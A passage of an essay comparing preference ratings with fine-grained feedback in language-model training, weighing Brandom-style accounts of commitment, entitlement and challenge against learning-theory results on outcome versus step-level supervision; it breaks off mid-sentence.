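# Does detailed feedback hold language models responsible for what they say? Marked errors, scored steps and written critiques compared with preference ratings

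## From preference ratings to comments on particular claims

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a vast body of documents, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. In the most familiar method, preference comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one without giving a reason. In other methods, the annotator, or a second model doing the annotator's job, gives more detailed feedback by marking each false sentence, scoring every step of a chain of reasoning, or explaining in writing what is wrong.

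Detailed feedback looks much like the way people respond to one another's statements. Someone who tells a friend, "No, the shop shuts at five," singles out a claim and treats the friend as answerable for it. Does an annotator who marks a model's false sentence treat the model the same way, while one who merely prefers another answer does not? This is a question for the philosophy of language as much as for machine learning. Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* shifts the debate about false model statements from whether a model's words refer to things in the world to questions of assertion, commitment and accountability.

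### How preference ratings train a model

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that applies three steps to a model that has already learned to imitate good answers.

The developers first collect comparisons by showing annotators a prompt (the user's question or instruction) with two or more answers and asking which they prefer. In one example from the tutorial, a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests an apology and a reasonable explanation. The rejected one advises the student to say they were busy, and adds that professors have to deal with it. The rejected answer is rude rather than factually wrong, but the dataset stores this pair in the same form as a pair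 in which one answer got a date wrong.

Next the developers fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the scalar reward. The annotators never supplied numbers, so something has to connect the numbers to their choices. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives A a probability of 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent. One justification for the formula assumes that the annotator perceives each answer's reward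 plus a random error and picks the answer with the larger total. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, this assumption gives exactly the formula.

Fitting adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices annotators made. The penalty for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the actual choice. This penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, and about 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding ten to every answer's reward would not change the penalty. Zeng and colleagues note that the data do not determine a unique reward function unless the reward of some reference answer is already known. The formula also assumes that preferences fit on one scale. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) observes that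 this limits the method to transitive preferences, where anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

The last step adjusts the policy, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule for choosing the next token. The policy writes answers to new prompts and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then shifts the policy's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, write the quantity to maximise as

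E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ initial policy)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and E is an average over many of them. KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and β sets the price of moving. The second term keeps the policy from straying too far from the model it started as. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the policy straight on the pairs.

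The reward model gives each answer a single number, however long the answer is. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains that this number is usually assigned to the final token, while every earlier token gets zero. The algorithm then has to work out which parts of the text led to that number, a problem known as credit assignment.

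### Commitment, entitlement and keeping score

The vocabulary for talking about responsible speakers comes largely from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. Suppose a woman tells two colleagues that the train leaves at six. She takes on what Brandom calls a commitment. She has to stand by the claim and by what follows from it, for instance that anyone who reaches the platform at half past six will be too late. She cannot then say that the same train leaves at seven unless she takes back the first claim.

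Her colleagues rely on her. One of them packs up early and passes the news to a third person. The other asks how she knows, which is a question about her entitlement, or standing to make the claim. Entitlement rests on reasons, evidence or somebody else's authority, so it would be enough that she had checked this morning's timetable or heard from the station staff. If she was remembering last winter's timetable, her colleagues will still treat her as having claimed that the train leaves at six, but no longer as entitled to claim it. She could also be entitled to a claim that is false, since this morning's timetable might contain a misprint.

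In Brandom's account, attributing a commitment or an entitlement to someone means treating them as having it. He calls the whole practice scorekeeping. Everyone in a conversation keeps track of what everyone, themselves included, has claimed and is entitled to claim, and updates that record as people speak. People can also sanction a performance, treating it as correct or incorrect by rewarding or punishing it, or challenge a claim, which suspends the speaker's entitlement to it until she defends it.

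Holding the woman responsible in this sense takes more than disliking what she said. If a colleague told her only that her advice was better yesterday, she would learn nothing about the train.

### One wrong answer, four kinds of feedback

Wu and colleagues' method trains on marks that annotators make on parts of an answer. They illustrate it with a question about the three most common gases in the atmosphere. The model's answer first describes the atmosphere as a layer of gases held in place by gravity, then ranks nitrogen first by volume of dry air, oxygen second and carbon dioxide third. The last claim is false, because argon is third, at a little over 0.9 per cent of dry air, while carbon dioxide makes up about 0.04 per cent.

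For a preference comparison, an annotator sees this answer (call it A) beside another, B, and picks B. Only that choice is recorded. The annotator may have been put off by the mistake about carbon dioxide or by the idle opening sentence, or may just have found B easier to read. If B had made the same mistake, the annotator might well have picked A for its clear ordering, and training would then have made the false claim more likely. Even when the annotator has a specific reason, the comparison doesn't record it. Wu and colleagues told the annotators who compared answers to judge by all the errors they could find, but did not ask them to write those errors down. If B differed from A only in having argon in place of carbon dioxide, the preference could hardly be about anything else. But two answers sampled from a model usually differ in many ways.

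An annotator who scores a whole answer doesn't compare it with a second text, so a poor answer can no longer pass by being the better of two. An annotator who gives A four out of ten faults A itself. But someone who saw only the score could not tell A from an answer that swapped nitrogen and oxygen and got argon right. The score also applies to all four of A's sentences, though three are true.

Fine-grained feedback identifies which part of an output has an error and what kind of error it is. Here, the annotator would mark the sentence about carbon dioxide as a factual error and leave the sentences about nitrogen and oxygen alone. The mark doesn't include the right answer or any reason for the verdict. Wu and colleagues also use a single category for claims that are incorrect and claims that annotators cannot verify from the reference passages, though in scorekeeping terms these are different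 faults. A speaker who says something incorrect has a commitment she ought to give up, whereas a speaker whose claim nobody can verify may be right but not have shown her entitlement to it.

Some later annotation schemes collect more detail. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators who like a passage can choose from a list of reasons, such as that it states a useful fact or draws a sensible conclusion. They can also record whether the passage draws on a retrieved document or the assistant produced it unaided, which is close to recording what entitles the assistant to say it.

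A critic might write, "Carbon dioxide is not the third most abundant gas in dry air. Argon is, with more than twenty times carbon dioxide's share." The critic identifies the false claim, corrects it and gives a reason that anyone can check, but does not say where the figures come from or whether the model had any basis for naming carbon dioxide. The critic also doesn't ask the model for its basis, as the colleague did with "how do you know?", and the correction doesn't need an answer.

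Written feedback can be even less detailed than this. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of training with written feedback, distinguishes critiques that state only whether the solution is correct, critiques that also give the right answer, and critiques that go through the solution step by step before the verdict. A critique of the first kind would convey no more about the argon answer than a failing mark.

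### Responsibility or efficiency

As feedback moves from comparisons to critiques, the annotator says more about a single claim. One hypothesis is that this brings the annotator closer to holding the model responsible. An annotator who prefers B attributes no particular claim to anyone, but one who marks the carbon dioxide sentence treats the model as having made that claim and got it wrong, much as the colleagues treat the woman as having said six o'clock. A critique adds a reason why the claim is wrong, which a speaker committed to the claim ought to answer.

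Philosophers who use Brandom's terms disagree about this. Arai and Tsugawa hold that negative preference feedback already works as a sanction in his sense. If they are right, a preference comparison alone holds the model to account to some degree, and marking a sentence only makes this more exact. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that model outputs circulate in conversation without the system undertaking commitments or bearing entitlements, and that more capable models do not change this. On that view, accountability stays with the people who use the output, and the annotator who marks the carbon dioxide sentence assesses a text without holding a speaker to anything.

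The rival hypothesis is that all these forms of feedback end as adjustments to weights and differ only in efficiency, with a detailed comment leading to the right adjustment after fewer examples. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a formal version of this idea, written about robots. It treats each kind of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less rationally, from a set of options, and therefore as evidence about a single reward function, the one the person wants the robot to maximise. In a comparison, the options are the two behaviours shown. When the person says "Do not go over the water", the options are all the things the person might have said, each of which corresponds to the behaviours that fit it. The paper also anticipates feedback on which part of a behaviour was good or bad, and treats it as a choice among segments. On this view,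 the critique about argon and the bare preference for B are both evidence about the same reward function, but the critique is more informative.

How Wu and colleagues use their annotations gives the rival view some support. They train a reward model for factual errors on the marks on false sentences, and when that model detects an error in a new sentence, the policy receives a reward of −1, or −0.5 after weighting. In their argon example, the annotator also supplies a correction, noting as missing information that argon is third. The policy never receives that note. Wu and colleagues turn such notes into comparisons between more and less complete answers, then fit another reward model to the comparisons with the same loss that preference training uses, and the policy receives that model's score.

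That does not settle the matter. Learning that argon is third also physically changes a person's brain, and nobody concludes that correcting people is merely an efficient way to change brains. Arai and Tsugawa likewise hold that a practice can be entirely physical and computational and still involve correctness. Written critiques are another problem for the rival view, because a developer can give the model a critique as text and have it revise its answer before any weights change, as *Critique-GRPO* does when it uses critiques to guide refinement.

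If the rival hypothesis is right and detailed feedback is only more efficient, enough comparisons should eventually produce the same model as a smaller number of critiques. If faulting a claim does something more, the model should treat the claim differently afterwards. For example, it might also give up what follows from the claim, or be able to defend a true claim when somebody asks how it knows. Even that would not persuade Fenoglio, who holds that no behaviour, however capable the system, can show that it has a standing among those who hold one another to account.

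## What it takes to hold a speaker responsible for a claim

Arai and Tsugawa count negative preference feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense. Whether they are right depends on what a sanction is. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit* (1994), his main book on language, Brandom discusses two kinds, one that changes how a person is likely to behave and one that changes what that person is entitled to do.

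### Sanctions as reinforcement

In that chapter, Brandom asks how people could do things correctly or incorrectly before anyone had put a rule into words. *Implicit Norms* (Salis, 2019) describes two demands that Brandom takes over from Wittgenstein. First, an account of norms must avoid a regress in which applying each rule requires another rule, so that nobody could ever begin. Second, it must not reduce norms to whatever people regularly do, because then a practice shared by a whole community could never be wrong.

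One way to meet both demands is to look at how people respond to each other's conduct. Brandom considers a version from the American philosopher John Haugeland, who imagined a community of conformist creatures in his essay "Heidegger on Being a Person" (1982). The creatures copy their neighbours and put pressure on any who behave differently. Over time their behaviour forms shared patterns, which Haugeland calls norms because the creatures enforce them and don't merely happen to share them. None of the creatures has to think about a rule. Approval and punishment work as reinforcement, making some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely.

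Brandom's example is a community without language whose members must show a leaf from a certain kind of tree before entering a particular hut. The others beat anyone who tries to enter without one. By beating people for this, they treat entering without a leaf as incorrect, and the leaf works as a licence, though nobody in the community could say so.

On Haugeland's view, a thumbs-down is enough to sustain a norm, even if the person who gives it doesn't single out a claim or have a reason to offer. If annotators regularly mark down rude answers and the model becomes less rude, they have done what the conformist creatures do when they sanction a neighbour for deviating. This assumes that a language model can be sanctioned, which Fenoglio would deny.

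Brandom has two objections to explaining norms this way. The first is that the beatings don't determine which rule the villagers are enforcing. Suppose they have dealt with thirty visitors, letting in everyone who showed an oak leaf and beating everyone who came with a beech leaf or with nothing. This record fits the rule "show an oak leaf". It also fits "show an oak leaf or a maple leaf", if nobody has yet tried maple, and "show an oak leaf until the roof needs replacing, and a beech leaf after that". Philosophers call such contrived rules gerrymandered. More beatings would eliminate some of the candidates, much as more data help a statistician narrow down which part of a text lowered its score, but infinitely many rules would still fit. Some of these rules would admit the next visitor and others wouldn't, so the reinforcement alone doesn't determine whether she is doing anything wrong.

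A defender of Haugeland could answer that the villagers are already disposed to treat the visitor with the maple leaf in some particular way. Their dispositions may well be enough to predict what will happen to her. But this answer equates the correct treatment of a visitor with whatever treatment the villagers are disposed to give, so it is open to Brandom's other objection.

People can get sanctions wrong. A villager might beat a visitor who did show the leaf, because the light was poor or he held an old grudge. We would say he punished an innocent person. But if doing wrong simply means doing what others beat you for, the visitor did wrong and the villager made no mistake. The community could beat those who beat people wrongly, but those beatings could be mistaken too. Brandom concludes that a performance is incorrect when it would be *correct* to punish it, whether or not anybody does.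 This explains one norm by another, and he accepts that the explanation never reaches a level without norms.

An annotator may mark a true sentence as false because she misread the reference passage. Developers who compare her labels with a colleague's assume that a label can be wrong, so they also assume a standard of correctness besides the labels.

### Sanctions that change a person's standing

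In Brandom's second version of the example, a villager who enters the hut without a leaf loses her right to attend the weekly festival instead of being beaten with a stick. The sanction takes effect even if she doesn't care about festivals and keeps entering the hut without a leaf. If she goes to the festival, she now does something wrong, though she was free to go the week before.

An observer could describe the beating entirely in terms of sticks and bruises, but describing the villager's loss of the right to attend the festival takes normative words, because it consists in what she may no longer do. The villagers might use sticks to keep her out, but Brandom thinks they need not. The penalty for attending without the right could be the loss of another right.

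Salis reports that Anandi Hattiangadi has criticised Brandom's account for failing to meet the two demands from Wittgenstein. Salis defends the account, partly by appeal to a correct understanding of sanctions. The abstract of *Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes the chapter as one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book. The festival example does not solve the gerrymandering problem, since a finite record of festival bans fits as many rules as a finite record of beatings. Brandom has declined to explain norms in terms of anything else.

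The contrast between the two sanctions doesn't depend on the rest of the theory, however, and is familiar from ordinary working life. After a reporter gets a story wrong, her editor may refuse to print anything more from her without a second source. Whether or not she becomes more careful, she can no longer get a claim into the paper on her word alone.

### What a speaker takes on by asserting something

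In the book's third chapter, Brandom applies the idea of standing to speech. Wanderer explains in *Brandom's Challenges* that, on this account, someone who makes a claim gains a kind of authority and accepts a responsibility that goes with it. When the woman in the office says that the train leaves at six, she licenses her colleagues to treat her as committed to that claim and to repeat it on her say-so. If somebody asks one of them how he knows, he can answer that she told him, and she is then responsible for defending the claim.

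Her responsibility to show that she is entitled to the claim arises only if someone challenges it appropriately. She can then cite the timetable or name the person who told her. Wanderer argues that the authority depends on the responsibility. If nobody could challenge a claim, nobody would have to defend one, and a colleague who passed the claim on would have nobody to refer questions to. Early in the book, Brandom describes challenges as auxiliary speech acts, but by this argument a practice without them would have no assertions.

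The speaker is entitled to her claim by default until someone challenges it. Her colleagues can believe her without checking the timetable, and she doesn't have to defend the claim in advance. If she did, she would also have to defend whatever she said in its defence, and so on without end.

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, gives a simple example of how a listener keeps score. Jill lists the claims Tom is committed to and stars those he is entitled to. When Tom says that boysenberries are red, Jill writes this down and adds that they are coloured, because she takes that to follow. If she has starred "red" and thinks that being red is good but inconclusive support for being edible, she will star "edible" too, unless Tom is committed to something incompatible with it. If Tom later takes back "red", Jill removes it and anything that was on the list only because of it.

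Suppose Tom has also said that boysenberries are blue. In MacFarlane's version, Jill then stars neither colour. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, instead reads Brandom as allowing that a person with two incompatible commitments may still be entitled to one of them. The difference would matter if a language model gave two dates for the same battle. On MacFarlane's version, a reader should rely on neither date until something settles the conflict, but on Laurier's the reader could keep relying on the date with good support.

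MacFarlane also finds a gap in the scorekeeping. Tom says that an apple is ripe and, when challenged, replies that it is a Winesap (a red variety) and that it is red. Jill accepts this as support and gives him back his star, although he may have guessed that the apple was ripe rather than inferred it from the colour. Jill doesn't record how Tom arrived at a claim. He is open to sanction for being committed to a claim without being entitled to it, however that came about. So Brandom's game, as MacFarlane understands it, has no separate penalty for a bad inference. This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the game to understand feedback on reasoning, because the inference from one line of a solution to the next can be bad even when both lines are true.

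### What a challenge does to a claim

Wanderer draws three conditions on a challenge from Brandom's account. A successful challenge suspends the speaker's entitlement to her claim, and it obliges her to show that she is entitled to it. A person can also make a challenge appropriately or inappropriately, so the speaker can recover her entitlement by successfully challenging the challenge.

Suppose a colleague says to the woman, "It can't leave at six, there are engineering works this week." She now has to defend what she said. Another colleague who was about to send the time to a friend should wait, because he can't repeat the claim on her authority while it is in doubt. If she replies that the works don't begin until next Monday, she has answered the objection and doesn't need to produce the timetable.

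Brandom's own illustration leaves out the obligation to respond. In it, a scorekeeper, A, treats C's challenge to B's claim as successful by withholding entitlement from B until B vindicates the claim. Wanderer points out that B and C need never meet. At breakfast, A might hear B say what time a train leaves. At lunch, A might hear C give a different time and stop relying on B, without B knowing. A's score would change just as it would after a real challenge, even though nobody had put B under any obligation to respond.

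Wanderer therefore argues that a challenge has to be addressed to the speaker, and that her recognition of it as addressed to her is part of what makes it a challenge. The reason is that a speaker who recognises a challenge and doesn't reply loses her entitlement, just as she would if she replied badly. Wanderer explains that once she has recognised the challenge, she can no longer merely ignore it, so saying nothing amounts to refusing it. Silence doesn't have this effect when the speaker is only asked for her reasons. Someone who has no doubts about the train might still be curious how the woman knew the time, and she could leave the question unanswered without damaging her claim.

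Wanderer allows that a speaker can address anyone who comes across her words, so the two people don't have to be face to face, and a written comment can be a challenge if it reaches the person it concerns. An annotator's mark in a training file is more like C's remark at lunch. It contradicts what the model wrote, and a scorekeeper who reads it will stop relying on the sentence, but the mark is not itself a challenge addressed to the model.

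The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had earlier made a related objection, that Brandom treats the interpreter as a public that assesses what a speaker says, when the interpreter should be an addressee who is expected to answer. Habermas compared this with a courtroom, where the judge and jury listen and assess who is winning, but the lawyers have to respond to each other. He held that the point of communication is for people to understand one another, so a theory of it should start with participants who answer each other rather than observers who assess them.

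In *Facts, Norms, and Normative Facts* (2000), Brandom accepts the description as largely fair, though he says challenges don't quite fit it. He denies that it is an objection, because he thinks language serves many purposes but has no overall point, whether mutual understanding or anything else. He agrees that speakers usually expect some reaction. But he argues that only creatures that already make assertions can have intentions and expectations in the full sense, so a theorist can't use these to explain what an assertion is. He accepts that people could therefore make claims and draw inferences in a practice where nobody ever spoke expecting an answer.

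If Brandom is right, an annotator who records a false sentence and never communicates with its author could still be keeping score, as a juror does. This doesn't refute Wanderer, whose argument rests on what a challenge must do in Brandom's own game, not on what the participants expect. A challenge must make the speaker defend the claim, and a juror's private verdict cannot do that.

### Blame for a falsehood and the duty to answer for it

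Holding someone to a claim can mean blaming her if it is false, or requiring her to defend it. In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) observes that philosophers have often called both "commitment". Marsili uses "accountability" for the liability to sanctions if the claim turns out to be false. These sanctions are mostly informal, such as a worse reputation as a source of information. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who compared an assertion to a binding oath. Marsili calls the duty to show that the claim is true when someone legitimately challenges it "discursive responsibility". A speaker can end this duty by taking the claim back. Marsili holds that a speaker commits herself to a claim only if she takes on both accountability and discursive responsibility.

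An examiner can penalise wrong answers without asking students to justify their answers. A student who writes the wrong date in a written exam loses a mark, and nobody asks where she got the date. In an oral exam, the examiner can ask, "Are you sure?" and the student has to give some grounds even if the date is right. A factual-error label is like the lost mark. It penalises a false claim but requires nothing from the author of a true one, who may have no idea why it is true.

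Marsili also thinks Brandom defines challenges too narrowly. On Marsili's reading, Brandom counts only assertions that are incompatible with the original claim, so if someone says that Prospero has brought some Prosecco, "He did not" would be a challenge but "How do you know?" would not. Marsili counts both, and adds that the question creates a more obvious expectation of a reply. By that standard, the written critique about argon is also a challenge, but it creates a less obvious expectation of a reply than a question would.

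The more firmly a speaker makes a claim, the more a challenger can fairly demand. If someone says, "I guess that Luca kissed Mara," it makes sense to ask why she thinks so, but it would be odd to ask, "Do you really know that?" because she never suggested that she did. Similarly, a language model that writes "probably 1952" is responsible for a weaker claim than one that writes "1952", and marking both simply as false ignores that difference.

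Some challenges are out of place. If a person says, "I am uttering a sentence," asking whether that is true is what Marsili calls redundant. The speaker is responsible for the claim, but its truth is obvious, so she has already met that responsibility. If she says, "Eat the damn cake!" the same question is illegitimate, because she couldn't show a command to be true. Much of what language models write is closer to the command. For example, an annotator who rejects the rude reply to the professor isn't disputing a claim.

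### Is a commitment something a speaker ought to honour?

Brandom says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. Laurier argues that they can't, because a person is permitted to do whatever she is obliged to do, but she can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it, like the woman who relied on last winter's timetable. A person can also be committed to doing something without having a reason to do it. A man who has said that he will kill his neighbour is committed to doing so, but it seems wrong to conclude that he has a reason to.

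Laurier then questions more broadly whether commitment is a normative notion at all. According to Brandom, someone can't be committed to the claim that the sky is red without also being committed to the claim that it isn't blue. Laurier points out that "can't" describes an impossibility here, not a rule she might break, so nobody can criticise her for having one commitment without the other. She can still say that the sky is red and refuse to accept that it isn't blue. That would be irrational, but the fault would lie in what she acknowledges, meaning the claims she actually endorses. Laurier suggests that norms about acknowledging claims could play the role that Brandom gives to relations between commitments.

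A follower of Brandom might reply that her refusal is a fault because she is committed to "not blue". Even if that is right, Laurier has identified when criticism can begin. An annotator can list a dozen consequences of a model's sentence without finding fault with anything. She needs to put a consequence to the model and see whether it accepts the consequence, withdraws the original claim or tries to keep the claim while denying what follows.

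### Six tests for a feedback signal

These arguments suggest six tests for whether a feedback signal holds a speaker responsible for a claim. Anyone who agrees with Haugeland will find them stricter than necessary, since he thinks reinforcement is enough for a norm. Tests 1 to 3 depend on the content of the signal and tests 4 to 6 on what people do with it, so the same written critique could pass the last three in a conversation and fail them in a training file.

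1. The signal picks out a claim. It has to single out something the speaker put forward as true. A low score for a whole answer doesn't do this, and neither does a complaint about the tone of one sentence.

2. It treats the speaker as bound by what follows from the claim. If Tom has to give up "boysenberries are red", he can't go on saying that they are coloured on the strength of it. Given Laurier's argument, the clearest case is a signal that asks the speaker either to accept a consequence or to give up the claim.

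3. It says what is wrong with the claim or with its support. These can come apart. In an example of Laurier's, the fact that a match is dry is a reason to think that it will light if struck, and the fact that it is extremely cold is a reason to think that it won't. A critic who mentions the cold can agree that the match is dry and still show that the speaker isn't entitled to her conclusion.

4. It changes what the speaker may go on to say, or what others may rely on the speaker for. The editor who asks for a second source does this. Making a speaker less likely to repeat a sentence is not enough by itself, because that could be true of the beatings at the hut as well.

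5. It calls for an answer. The signal has to reach the speaker, and failing to reply has to count against the claim. This test comes from Wanderer's argument. Brandom's reply to Habermas suggests that he would not insist on it for every kind of scorekeeping.

6. The speaker can contest it. An annotator may be wrong, and a speaker who shows this should get her entitlement back. If a mark of "false" goes into training as the last word on the matter, it fails this test even when the annotator is right.

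## What a comparison, a label and a sentence can each convey

An annotator who must pick one of two answers, with no ties allowed, conveys at most one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no reply can. Her choice conveys the full bit only if both answers were equally likely to be picked. If a reward model can already predict it with 95 per cent confidence, her choice conveys about 0.29 bits on average. Allowing ties raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) mentions work that allows ties, and notes that comparisons still omit how strongly the annotator prefers an answer.

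Other signals can convey more than one bit. A score from one to ten can convey up to 3.3 bits, and separate true-or-false marks on the four sentences of the argon answer can convey up to four. A written comment has no fixed maximum. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a comment can locate an error, name a broken constraint or suggest a fix, whereas a pass-or-fail reward or a preference label supplies one bit per attempt.

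But even a small signal can single out a claim. If someone asks a fact-checker only whether carbon dioxide is the third most common gas in dry air, her "no" conveys at most one bit, but it is clear which claim she rejects. A score to ten decimal places could convey 33 bits without pointing to any sentence. A comparison's one bit is about two whole answers rather than any particular claim in them.

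In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) calculated how much a learner gains from more specific feedback. Their learner has to find a hidden solution with L steps, choosing each step from S possibilities. They measure difficulty as, roughly, the number of attempts that could each still teach the learner something new about the reward. The last column gives this difficulty, ignoring constant factors, for five steps with ten possibilities each.

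| Feedback on an attempt | Difficulty grows as | L = 5, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The whole correct solution | constant | 1 |

Telling the learner only that its solution is wrong eliminates one of the 100,000 possible solutions. If the learner is told that step three is the first wrong one, it can keep the first two steps and has at most nine other options to try for the third. Most of this reduction in the search comes from locating the error, and none of it requires explaining why the step is wrong. The calculation also assumes that the learner can interpret the feedback, which is a bigger assumption for a written critique than for a step number.

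### Finding a bad step from whole-answer scores

The verdict in that example is unusually uninformative, because a solution with four correct steps out of five gets the same zero as one with none. A score that rises with each correct step is far more useful.

Scores for whole answers can reveal which claim is false even if no annotator marks it. Suppose annotators score each answer by the number of true claims it contains, without saying which ones are true. If an answer containing claims A and B scores 2, both claims are true. If another answer containing B and C scores 1, C must be false, because B is already known to be true.

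Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. They treat an answer as a series of steps, each with its own reward, and suppose that the learner sees only the total. Real scores are noisy and rarely fit any assignment exactly, so the method is least squares. From a set R of candidate reward functions, the learner chooses the one that minimises

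Σ (r(answer) − score)²

where r(answer) adds up the rewards that the candidate r gives to the answer's steps, and the sum runs over all the scored answers. Call the chosen function r̂. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √( C(π, π_off) · log(|R|/δ) / n )

J(π) is the average total reward that π would actually earn, and J_r̂(π) is the estimate of that total from the fitted step rewards. H is the number of steps in an answer, n is the number of scored answers, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The theorem assumes that the true reward function is one of the candidates.

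The coverage coefficient C(π, π_off) is the largest ratio between how often π takes some step in some situation and how often π_off, the policy that wrote the answers in the data, takes the same step there. Suppose that A and C always appear together in the data. An answer with all three claims scores 2 and an answer with A and C scores 1. B must then be worth 1, but either A or C could be the true one. A policy that writes A without C takes a step that never occurs in the data, so its coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. For a policy that always writes both, the uncertainty doesn't matter, because only the sum of their values affects its total.

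Errors can also cancel within an answer. The fitted function might overrate an opening by 0.3 and underrate the ending by 0.3, and the total would still be right. Jia and colleagues address this in their proof by considering situations that many answers pass through. If the data combine that opening with several endings, the error will show up in some of the totals, unless every ending has the same compensating error. In that case the errors also cancel when a new policy passes through the same situation, so its predicted total is accurate even though the scores for the opening and the ending are both wrong. Theorem 1 bounds the error in totals, but not in the score for any single step.

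Within those limits, a developer can fit step rewards on half the data, use them to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and pass the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given coverage, learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in H. This is the best formal support for the hypothesis that the only advantage of detailed feedback is efficiency.

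Two later papers estimate the difference in efficiency. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) found that learning from totals requires more examples by a factor of H, the number of steps, so solutions of twenty steps need roughly twenty times as many. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which counts labelled examples under different assumptions, derives a ratio that grows as H/ln H and reports a measured ratio of 6.7 for chains of twenty steps.

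### The same calculation with comparisons

Jia and colleagues extend the theorem to preference data by replacing least squares with a Bradley–Terry fit. The bound is now on the difference in reward between two policies' answers, and it is larger by a factor of V·e^(2V), where V is the largest total reward an answer can earn. This factor is about 7 when V is 1 and about 1,200 when V is 3. When one answer is much better than another, annotators almost always choose it, so further comparisons add little information about how much better it is.

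In the example with three claims, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A+B to B+C about 73 per cent of the time, prefer A+B to A+C just as often, and split evenly between B+C and A+C. Working backwards from those frequencies, we find that A and B are each worth 1 more than C. So comparisons can show which claim is weakest even if no annotator points to it.

They don't show that C is false, however. Values of 2, 2 and 1 would produce the same choices as 1, 1 and 0, because every answer here contains two claims and adding 1 to each claim raises every answer by 2. C might be false, or true but less interesting than the others. Comparing A+B with A+B+C would show whether adding C makes an answer worse, but a true claim can do that by being irrelevant. Adding the same amount to every total doesn't change which policy is best, as Ren and Xie note, but it matters to someone who wants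 to know whether a claim was wrong.

### Long answers and checks along the way

The coverage condition is hard to meet for a language model. Suppose a text involves twenty choices between two options, and the old policy picks at random while the new one always takes the first option. If the situation at each choice doesn't depend on earlier choices, the coverage coefficient is only 2. But developers usually treat the whole text so far as the situation. The old policy writes the new policy's text about once in a million attempts, so the coefficient is then about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, when each token counts as a step, coverage of steps amounts to coverage of whole answers.

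The theorem also assumes that step rewards add up, which doesn't hold for a proof, since one invalid step makes the whole proof invalid. Ren and Xie show that when an answer counts only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H examples even with good coverage, because nearly every attempt scores zero. For twenty steps that is again about a million. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that collect their own data. They found near-equivalence between learning from totals and learning from step rewards under a similar coverage condition. But they also constructed two-step problems in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when learning from totals, and roughly as the square of that number with step rewards.

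Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, explains why early steps are especially difficult to judge from the outcome. A solver may recover from an early mistake or spoil a good start, so good and bad beginnings come to look alike as the solution continues. To tell whether a step was good or bad from outcomes d steps later, with a total error rate of ε, a learner needs at least

n ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η^d · Δ²)

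outcomes. Δ² measures how different the good and bad versions are at first, and η, a number below 1, is the most of that difference that can survive each further step. Take η = 0.7, Δ² = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. A step 20 steps before the outcome requires about 10,000 outcomes, and a step 100 steps before it requires about 25 million billion. Sampling many continuations from the same point helps only a little, because they tend to share mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations are worth no more than five independent ones.

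Emadi therefore considers supervision at intervals of k steps. If k is 1, nearly every step gets a label, and if k is at least H, only the outcome does. Checking a 100-step solution every 20 steps keeps each step within 20 steps of the next check, which reduces the minimum from 25 million billion to 10,000. Evenly spaced checks work best when the signal fades at the same rate throughout. If each check covers the solution so far, a failure at step 40 after a pass at step 20 also narrows the fault to 20 steps, but a failed check identifies a single step only when k is 1.

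This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem. In Emadi's setting the coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length, so the theorem allows the amount of data to grow exponentially too.

### A useful step can be false

So far the hidden step rewards have stood for the quality of each step, whatever the annotators meant by that. Developers can also calculate step rewards from outcomes directly. They stop a solution partway, let some policy μ finish it many times, and record how often it reaches the right answer. The advantage of a step a in situation s is

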